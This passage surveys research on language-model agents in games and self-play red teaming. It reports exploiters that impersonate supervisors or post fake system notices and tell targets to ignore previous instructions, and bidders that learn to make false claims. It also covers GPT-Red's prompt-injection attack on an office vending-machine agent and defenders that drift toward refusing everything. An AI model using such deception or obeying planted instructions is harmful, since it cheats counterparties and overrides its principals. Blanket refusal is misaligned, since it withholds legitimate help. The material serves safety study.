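In bargaining, the target can guarantee itself zero by refusing every offer, so losing on average is a mistake whatever the opponent does. The exploiter's profit alone does not prove a weakness, because bargaining is not zero-sum.

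Ordinary self-play would not have exposed the mistake. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself with the original prompt, the copy took 20.25 units, which looks like sensible bargaining between equals. The search exposed the weakness by changing only the copy's prompt.

### Auctions, sales and shared projects

The exploiter also gained against every target in the other three games. In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. The exploiter's average profit rose from about 4 to 14 with the original prompt to about 17 to 29 with the best one. Against GPT-OSS-120B it averaged 29.15, so it paid less than one unit for the item on average.

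In the second game, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiates with a buyer who values the service at 80, again leaving 40 units to share. The exploiter played the buyer and gained more than 40 units on average against every target except GPT-5.2, so the other five sold below cost on average. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, selling at about 20.

In the last game, a shared project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. If each contributes 50, each gains 20. The exploiter persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to pay the full 100 in every match, so the model lost 30 and the exploiter gained 70. Against the other targets, the exploiter gained an average of between 30 and 45.5, compared with 16 to 21 before the search.

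### How the exploiter persuaded its targets

Some of the exploiter's messages were ordinary haggling, with low opening offers and invented deadlines. In others, it posed as an official source. In the bargaining game, it claimed that a display fault had swapped the players' shares, so an offer shown as 95 units for the exploiter and 5 for the target would really give the target 95. In the auction, it posed as a supervisor and announced that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the project game, it warned that the system might record only the first contribution, so the target should cover nearly the whole cost.

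Wang, Politi and colleagues say that the exploiter did not rely mainly on prompt injection, which means sending a model instructions meant to override the ones it already has. Their examples make this doubtful. Several messages tell the target to ignore its previous instructions, and the researchers label some groups of messages as prompt injection. The paper does not show how much of the profit came from each tactic.

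The difference matters for fixing the problem. A model that obeys a fake system notice is failing to distinguish its instructions from its opponent's messages, and might bargain well if the notice were filtered out. But if a model sells below cost after hard haggling, it is bad at negotiating. Repeating the search with an exploiter that could send only numerical offers would help separate the two faults.

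### Did the repair work?

The researchers then tried to repair the targets without retraining them. They collected each target's worst matches and asked the same model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added these rules to its prompt and played the matches again.

In the bargaining game, all six targets now made a profit on average, from 1.55 units for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. In the auction, the exploiter no longer won any match with a profit of 25 or more. A few lines of text had this much effect, which suggests that the losses depended heavily on the minimal original prompts. A company would normally give a negotiating agent fuller instructions.

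The repaired targets still earned much less than the 20 units they would get from an even split. The averages don't show whether they refused many deals or accepted small shares in most of them. A target that rejected every deal would never lose money but would be useless as a negotiator.

The published results for the repaired targets come from matches against the same exploiters that had produced the bad matches. KataGo also did well against the original ring exploiter after training on ring positions, but then lost to a retrained one. Wang, Politi and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most repaired targets still did well against newly optimised exploiters and that a minority needed further rounds of repair. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last.

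### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In the bargaining experiments, only the exploiter adapted. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents instead revise their own strategies after competing for contracts. The simulation, called the Bidding Arena, contains 50 scenarios. In each, a client describes a job and two bidders compete for it. The bidders have private profiles listing their real abilities, costs and timetables. The client sees only what the bidders say, while an auditor also sees the profiles and counts the false claims afterwards. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

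To revise its strategy, an agent reviewed a completed session and rewrote its own instructions. The following results are from the version in which nobody told the agents whether they could deceive:

| Model | Win rate, before → after | Sessions with a false claim | Turns containing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
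| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

Every model deceived more and won more often after revising its strategy. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception, which they call an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. The experiment did not test this, because it never introduced a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers to see whether honesty would spread. It also allowed only one revision, so it cannot show whether deception would keep increasing. Deception was already common before the revision, when all six models made a false claim in at least 84% of sessions.

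The researchers' own results give some reason to doubt that the extra deception caused the extra wins. In a version with several rounds of dialogue and no revision, they compared agents explicitly permitted to deceive with agents given no instructions about deception. Permission increased the share of deceptive turns in all seven pairings of models, but the reported win rate fell in six and stayed the same in the other. An agent that reviews a session also sees its opponent's bid, so it could learn a lot about what clients like without learning anything about lying.

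The researchers also guided some agents towards honesty and others towards deception as they revised. Both groups could win often. Gemini won every contract after honesty-guided revision, although its bids were not honest. Fewer of its turns contained deception, but it made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would have done.

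Ying and colleagues also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations than honest ones. They tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Deception-guided Qwen won all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%, which would be six of nine. That difference of only three contracts is weak evidence that deceptive strategies generally transfer better.

The set-up may also have favoured deception. The agents won no more than 12% of contracts in their first single bids, which suggests that they usually had the weaker profile. If so, a truthful bid would normally have lost to a better-qualified rival. The client could not check claims, and bidders had no reputation to lose. All six models made false claims, with and without permission, so the tendency seems fairly stable under these conditions. How often false claims win contracts could change a great deal if the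 client asked for references.

### Cooperation with copies and with other models

A model can also look cooperative only because of its opponent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four openly available models in two-player, two-action games. One was a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments.

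In self-play, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time. The larger models also cooperated throughout when paired with one another. But when any of them faced Llama-3-8B, both players soon defected. Judging by the published averages, the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds.

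The researchers call this collapse contagious and warn about what one defecting agent could do in a mixed population. However, their experiments used only pairs, so they do not show defection spreading from one partnership to another. The larger models' response was also sensible, because a player that keeps cooperating with a constant defector earns nothing, while one that defects too earns 1 point a round. Cross-play shows that the larger models stop cooperating when their partner defects. Self-play alone could not have shown whether their cooperation depended on their partner's.

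### When the wording decides the strategy

How often the models cooperated in self-play depended on the game's wording, so the larger models can't simply be classed as conditional cooperators, or Llama-3-8B as a defector. When the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" but kept the game's structure, cooperation by the three larger models fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. Llama-3-8B's cooperation rose from 2% to 72%, though its results varied widely between runs.

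Llama-3-8B was also sensitive to smaller changes. With the original action names but no mention of the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated about half the time. When the researchers also doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the incentives unchanged, it cooperated in every round. Its defection seems to come from recognising a famous game rather than from comparing the payoffs.

The researchers found a matching pattern inside the networks when they estimated which action each model favoured after each layer of processing. In Llama-3-8B, the estimates favoured defection in the early layers, shifted strongly towards cooperation in the later ones, and shifted back towards defection in the last layer. The late shift towards cooperation disappeared under the neutral names. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, the three larger models cooperated at most 39% of the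 time.

Having to reason step by step before each move made Llama-3-70B defect almost always, even against a copy of itself. The two Qwen models also defected more, but less consistently.

The order of the options may also matter. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers opera and the other football. When the models answered without reasoning, eleven of the twelve cross-play pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model played the role that preferred it. Opera was also the first option in the prompt, so the models may have been favouring the player who preferred opera or choosing whichever option came first. Listing football first would help show which explanation is right.

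In matching pennies, the larger models chose each action about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but largely by alternating, which is easy to predict. The player in one seat finished up to 64 points ahead after 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage moved to the other seat in eleven of the twelve pairings. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that measuring only how often a model chooses each action can make exploitable play look like an equilibrium.

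These were small and relatively old models, and newer ones may depend less on wording. But the experiments show how to check for that dependence by changing names, reordering options and rescaling payoffs. A tendency that persists through these changes is more likely to be a real strategy than one observed under a single prompt.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

The same problem arises on a larger scale in a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

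On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Each action had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description.

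In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but the simulation included random accidents that could escalate nuclear-level actions, and these turned its choice into all-out war.

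Press accounts differ on what the 95% refers to. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the summary from Payne's own university, King's College London, reported that they threatened nuclear strikes in 95%.

The paper reports nuclear use in 95% of games and nuclear signals by both sides in 95%, but its count of nuclear use may be too high because it includes every action with a value of 450 or more. A limited nuclear strike has a value of 450, but a threat to destroy major cities has a value of 850 and a final warning 950, and neither involves firing a weapon. A game with only threats like these would therefore count as nuclear use. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike. Models deliberately fired nuclear weapons in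 at most 20 games, and possibly fewer.

### How far did the rules reward escalation?

After each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A five-point lead won the game outright. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner unless a leader surrendered or both sides launched all-out attacks. A concession would normally have lost ground immediately, so it is less surprising that no model made one.

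The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the leader was told that backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, the leader was told that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In a third, the leader was told that defeat would end the regime and that the leader must consider every option.

thinkingaides, in *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post about the tournament, attributes the escalation to the zero-sum rules. This is probably part of the explanation, but the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached a threat against cities within 16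 turns.

Replaying the games with one rule changed would help separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the rules. For example, both sides could lose points whenever either used a nuclear weapon. If the models then stopped using them, the original result would mainly reflect the scoring. Payne's finding that threats rarely worked needs the same check. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but the rules usually penalised backing down.

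### Deadlines and last moves

Deadlines seem to have changed how the models played. Without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, and its median highest action was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and the median rose to 900. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline and only two of six with one.

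Payne argues that time pressure overcame restraint that GPT-5.2 had learned in training. But he acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The imminent nuclear attack and the threat to the regime appeared only in games with deadlines. Adding a deadline to the scenario about allies, and removing it from the others, would help distinguish the effect of time pressure from that of the more alarming scenarios.

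Another explanation does not assume any change of character. If territory on the final turn decides the winner, a leader who escalates on that turn gains ground and the opponent has no chance to reply. Defecting in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe for the same reason. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. Claude made a similar move in a game without a stated deadline. On turn 40, the last the rules allowed, it announced that it would move tactical weapons forward but instead threatened the enemy's cities.

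Claude's success without deadlines may also have depended on its opponents. At low levels of escalation it usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of cases. The other models could see this pattern in their record of recent turns but did not adapt. An opponent that expected Claude to go further than its nuclear signals might have done much better. Each model played only two others and itself, so the tournament cannot show whether any of their strategies would hold up against an opponent that tried to exploit them.

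### What follows for policy?

Payne says the sample is small. Claude had the best record, winning 8 of its 12 matches against the other models. Even if the matches were independent and equally difficult, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The findings had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

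All the players in the tournament's 21 games were language models, so there is no human result to compare theirs with. Clark (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Import AI 446* that language models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans in the same scenario.

Payne says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. He suggests using simulations to study crises after checking them against what is known about human reasoning, but his more immediate recommendation is for safety testing. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in one group of scenarios and extremely aggressive in another. The deadline, the story or the chance of an unanswered last move may have caused the difference, but in any case, a tester who had run only the first group would have badly misjudged the model.

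## Can language models find their own safety failures by attacking copies of themselves?

The exploiter in the bargaining experiments learned only from profit. Developers can instead reward an attacker for making a language model break its safety rules. This automates red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In self-play red teaming, developers also train the defending model. They reward the attacker for causing failures and the defender for resisting them, so each faces an opponent that keeps improving.

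The attacks are mainly jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that the model should refuse to give. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

### One model in both roles

Safety training usually alternates between collecting attacks on a fixed model and retraining the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers then specialise in weaknesses that no longer exist, while defenders always lag behind new attacks. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single language model to attack and defend at the same time.

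The attacker starts with a plain request from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. It rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The same model then replies as the defender, with different instructions. Each side reasons before it writes, and its reasoning is hidden from the other.

A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one reward for the harmlessness of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If both rewards have a size of 1, its scores are:

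| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite score, plus a reward for keeping the original request's intent. Both roles are also rewarded for using the required format. Reinforcement learning then updates the model using the results from both roles.

### Why an equilibrium should be safe

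Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version of this game. The defender's reward is negative for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one, and a refusal always earns zero. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.

At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average reward must be at least zero, because otherwise it would do better by refusing everything. The attacker must already be using the prompts that hurt the defender most, because otherwise it would do better by switching. So no prompt can push the defender's reward below zero, even one that never came up in training. If the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, that reply must be safe.

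If the defender's replies vary, the argument limits only their average reward. A defender could answer some rare prompt with a useful reply worth 0.5 nine times in ten and a harmful reply worth −1 one time in ten, and still average 0.35. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice, so the theorem describes where training should lead but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

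### Did Self-RedTeam make models safer?

The researchers trained five fairly small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, including a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for the largest Qwen model and from 67.5% to 21.4% for the ordinary Llama model.

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, matches the Llama model's result on undisguised harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The model already refused most of those requests, so the results on disguised ones are better evidence of how well the method works.

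Attacks that adapt to the target were harder to resist. One program, which plans an attack over several messages, succeeded against the largest Qwen model 76% of the time before training and 66% afterwards. The success rate of another, which keeps refining a single message, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. These tests used different classifiers from the one used in training, so the improvement did not come only from learning to score well with that classifier.

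Training against a changing attacker helped. Disguised requests succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5% when the researchers trained the same Qwen model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also practised ordinary conversation. Self-play without that practice cut the attacks' success rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. The researchers gave up some resistance to attack to keep the model useful, and with conversation practice its win rate was 38.1%.

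Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%. In self-play the defender learns too, so a tactic that the attacker keeps repeating soon stops working.

### The defender that refuses everything

An equilibrium can be safe without being useful. In *The Attacker in the Mirror* (May 2026), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues examine the equilibria of the game in the safety theorem. These range from an ideal defender that refuses malicious requests and answers all others as well as possible to a defender that refuses everything.

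The second is an equilibrium only if the attacker sends only requests for which no answer earns more than a refusal. The defender then gains nothing by answering, since a refusal earns zero and an answer risks −1. The attacker gains nothing by changing its requests, because none can lower a refusing defender's score below zero. The ideal defender also scores zero against such an attacker, so the rewards don't favour either defender during training.

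*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, gives a proof that removes the condition on the attacker. It analyses a game that scores only conversations with malicious users. The defender gets −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and zero otherwise. As long as refusing can never cause harm by itself, refusing every message is optimal, because it scores zero, the maximum, against every possible attacker.

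If the classifier labels requests correctly, blanket refusal is not an equilibrium of the game used in Self-RedTeam's training, because half of the requests are harmless. In the table of scores, a defender that refuses everything earns 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, for an average of 1, while one that refuses only harmful requests averages 2. The attacker also gains by making harmless requests look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse them. These proofs therefore do not show that the training leads to blanket refusal. The objection does apply to the theorem, because a useless defender can satisfy its guarantee.

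After Self-RedTeam training, the share of harmless requests that the ordinary Llama model answered rose from 92.4% to 94.9% in one test and fell from 98.4% to 93.6% in another. On the second test, the share fell further for the Llama model without earlier safety training, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues propose treating safety as a requirement and choosing, among the defenders that never allow harm, the one that is most helpful in its worst case with a harmless user. This rules out blanket refusal whenever a safe and useful defender exists.

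Such a defender may need a long memory, because a harmful request can be spread over several messages that each look innocent. The last message could just as easily come from a harmless user with a different purpose. If the defender can't see the earlier messages that distinguish the two users, it has to treat them alike, and either risk harm or refuse a legitimate request. The researchers prove that no fixed number of recent messages is always enough. Their solution is for the defender to keep a running record of whatever affects safety.

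They also trained attackers and defenders on conversations of this kind. On WildJailbreak, the success rate of attacks on a Qwen3.6 model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a Gemma 4 model, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while harmless refusals rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Gemma's harmless refusals rose by more than its attack success rate fell, so some of its apparent gain in safety may come from being more reluctant to answer any request.

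### What happens when both roles share their weights?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* makes a second objection, which concerns how Self-RedTeam learns. The attacker and the defender are the same network, so every adjustment for one role also changes the other. In simplified form, the combined update after one exchange is

*r* × (∇ log π(reply) − ∇ log π(attack)),

where *r* is the defender's reward, π is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely.

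If the defender resists, *r* is positive, and the update makes its reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because the attacker and defender share the same weights. The model drifts towards a compromise in which it writes attacks it can already handle, which no longer challenge the defender much. They call this self-consistency.

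Any attacker should produce fewer of the attacks that fail, and any improvement in the defender should lower the attacker's success rate. But when the two roles share weights, training the defender can also change how well the attacker writes attacks. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two roles' updates align, which the formula doesn't specify. Because the roles receive different instructions, a network might learn to keep them largely separate. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role, and their self-play attacker remained more varied than one trained against a fixed defender. Sharing weights can therefore weaken the attacks, but measuring by how much requires experiments.

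### Giving each role its own adapter

La Malfa and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the roles apart without training two full models. They froze the original model and gave the attacker and defender one adapter each, a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged. For the largest model they trained, an adapter added at most about 2% to the number of weights.

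To compare the attackers, the researchers had each one write 100 attacks on the same untrained model, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the reply gave real help with the harmful request. They then matched each method's attackers with the other method's defenders, a form of cross-play:

| Attacker | Target | Success, 3B model | Success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
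| Separate adapters | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Defender with its own adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Defender with shared weights | 17% | 18% |

Sizes are in billions of parameters. The first two rows test the attackers more cleanly because they share the same target. The results in the last two rows could be due to stronger attackers, weaker defenders or both.

Better attackers did not always produce better defenders. With the 3B model, disguised requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 72.1% of the time against the defender with its own adapter and 88.5% against the one with shared weights. With the 14B model the order was reversed, at 70.6% and 66.1%, and the shared-weights version did better on five of the seven measures of refusing harmful requests. Separation may matter less in a larger network, which has more room to keep two roles apart. (These rates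 should not be set against those in Liu and colleagues' paper. The untrained 14B model scored 74.2% on WildJailbreak there and 84.5% here, so the tests evidently differed.)

The experiment changed two things at once, since Self-RedTeam shares its weights between roles and also retrains all of those weights. Adapters leave the original model intact, which could help a small model whether or not the roles share weights. Training one shared adapter for both roles would help separate the two effects. Training with adapters also sometimes broke down, and the model produced nonsense, such as a long string of exclamation marks.

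### Giving the defender a real task

Another way to discourage blanket refusal is to give the defender a task to finish. Suppose an agent has to summarise a set of emails, one of which contains planted instructions to send private files to a stranger. If the reward depends only on whether the agent obeyed the planted instructions, an agent that stops working gets the full reward. If the reward also requires a finished summary, stopping earns nothing, and the best policy is to ignore the planted instructions and write the summary.

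This works for indirect prompt injection because the agent still has a legitimate task to complete. A jailbreak usually contains no such task, so training has to mix in separate harmless requests, as Self-RedTeam does.

Rewarding task performance also means the game may not be zero-sum. If an agent ignores the planted instructions but writes a poor summary, neither side succeeds. The proof of safety at equilibrium then no longer applies directly.

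### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a system that used this kind of reward on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker, GPT-Red, began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5. Because the attacker and its defenders are separate models, their updates do not interfere with each other as they might in Self-RedTeam, but models from one family may well share blind spots.

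Each round gives a defender an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code. The training program chooses a place where an attacker could plausibly plant something, and a goal for the attack, such as stealing simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the program checks that the attack is valid, inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Both then learn from the result.

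The checks prevent GPT-Red from winning in ways that a real attacker could not. GPT-Red may change a single tool result or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. Ordinary code and language models check each submission, sometimes including its length and format, and an invalid attack receives no reward. In jailbreak training, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden information and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because a reply would give the user no new information.

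An attacker can still find flaws in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender had to avoid emojis and symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader would have counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. This is degenerate behaviour by the attacker, and it means that a high success rate in training may include wins that aren't safety failures.

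### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Liu and colleagues had seen something similar with a fixed defender, but in these experiments the defender was learning too, so self-play alone did not guarantee varied tactics.

Wallace and colleagues responded by using many defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one may fail on another, so it is worth probing each defender for its own weaknesses. They checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had evidently adapted to its targets.

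The researchers also looked for the cycling that self-play can get stuck in. In one set of tests, they matched attackers from different stages of training with defenders from different stages. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, old or new. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

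OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. It removed the human-written attacks and had language models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also try drafts, succeeded in far more scenarios than the people and in more than GPT-5.5.

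Practice on the target probably explains part of GPT-Red's lead over the human attacks, since such practice helped GPT-5.5 so much. GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the training itself worked. A second test, with ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, supports this. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

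Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it did not consider. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals in advance, so it could not test for this. Much of a human red-teamer's value may come from noticing dangers that nobody has identified yet.

GPT-Red also attacked an agent in real use, which Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

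GPT-Red achieved all three. In its attack on the real agent, it impersonated a trusted administrator, much as the exploiter in the auction games had posed as a supervisor. GPT-Red did not know exactly which model ran the agent or how the surrounding software worked, so the result shows that an attack developed in simulation can succeed outside it. But the test covered only one agent in one office, so it gives little evidence of how often such attacks would transfer to systems that resemble their simulations less closely.

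### How much did it protect GPT-5.6?

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. Its models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from weaker versions of the attacker. GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. After the researchers corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human attacks from the competition.

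Other held-out tests were harder. In one, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole sets of tasks and all agentic coding out of training. The average share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model below 100%. Even so, the figure below 4% clearly doesn't apply to every kind of attack.

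The largest reported gain was against messages that imitate the target's reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red had discovered this kind of attack during its training, so the result shows that a model can learn to resist a known type of attack.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and many of them used GPT-Red, the same attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. GPT-Red could adapt its messages to GPT-5.6, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks. But KataGo's ring training worked much better against the original exploiter than against a retrained one. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it, preferably one built by another organisation. That attacker should also use images, jailbreaks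 and attacks spread over several messages, which GPT-Red has been trained on less.

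## Why do simulated opponents miss the same flaws as the agent they test?

A newly trained attacker is a better test than an old one, but it can still miss a flaw if it is too similar to its target. A shared blind spot is a flaw that an agent and its simulated opponents have in common, so their matches never reveal it. Copies of an agent seldom reach positions that neither would choose. They also develop private conventions, which hide how poorly they would perform with any other partner. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

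### Positions that copies never reach

An agent learns only from the positions that come up in its matches. In self-play, both sides use the same policy, so a position that requires several moves the policy rarely chooses will almost never arise. Suppose a flaw matters only after five particular moves, and the policy chooses each one 1% of the time. The sequence then occurs once in 10 billion matches, and a training run of 100 million matches has about a 1% chance of including it. One appearance would also teach the agent very little, because the opponent, using the same policy, would still have to find the moves that exploit the flaw.

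KataGo's weakness against rings of stones probably stayed hidden partly because rings are rare in sensible play. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since later versions trained on ring positions and still lost to new exploiters.

The reward adds to the problem because self-play rewards exploration only when it soon helps an agent win (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025, *Foundation Model Self-Play*). An agent that would have to play worse for a while before finding a winning strategy tends to keep its current one. Starting some matches from unusual positions helps with both problems, but someone has to choose the positions or generate them at random.

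### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn and one of a limited number of tokens to give a partner a hint about the colour or number of their cards. Partners who have practised together can also use hints as a code.

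Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random starting points per design. They then compared each agent's score with its training partner and its average score with the other agents trained by the same method:

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
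| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so nobody could have used them to predict which agents would fail with a new partner. The self-play agents failed because they had learned different codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its worst partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

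Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, makes such codes useless during training. Changing the names of the colours in Hanabi does not change the game, and five colours can be renamed in 120 ways. In each training match, the program gives each player its own random renaming. If one player uses blue to mean "discard", its partner may see that hint as red, so the code earns nothing. The agent therefore learns the policy with the highest average score over all renamings:

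maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, φ is a renaming and J is the expected score. The same method solves the lever game described earlier. When the program shuffles the nine identical levers separately for each player, the agents learn to pull the distinctive one.

Some codes still work after the colours are shuffled. For example, one pair of Other-Play agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with larger networks disagreed in more ways. Card prediction, in which the agent also learns to predict whether each card is playable, helped further by encouraging it to act on what it knew about the cards.

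Other-Play also requires the designer to specify which renamings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes this requirement by having agents discover transformations that preserve their expected score. The use of 11 such transformations improved coordination between separately trained agents.

### How different do the partners have to be?

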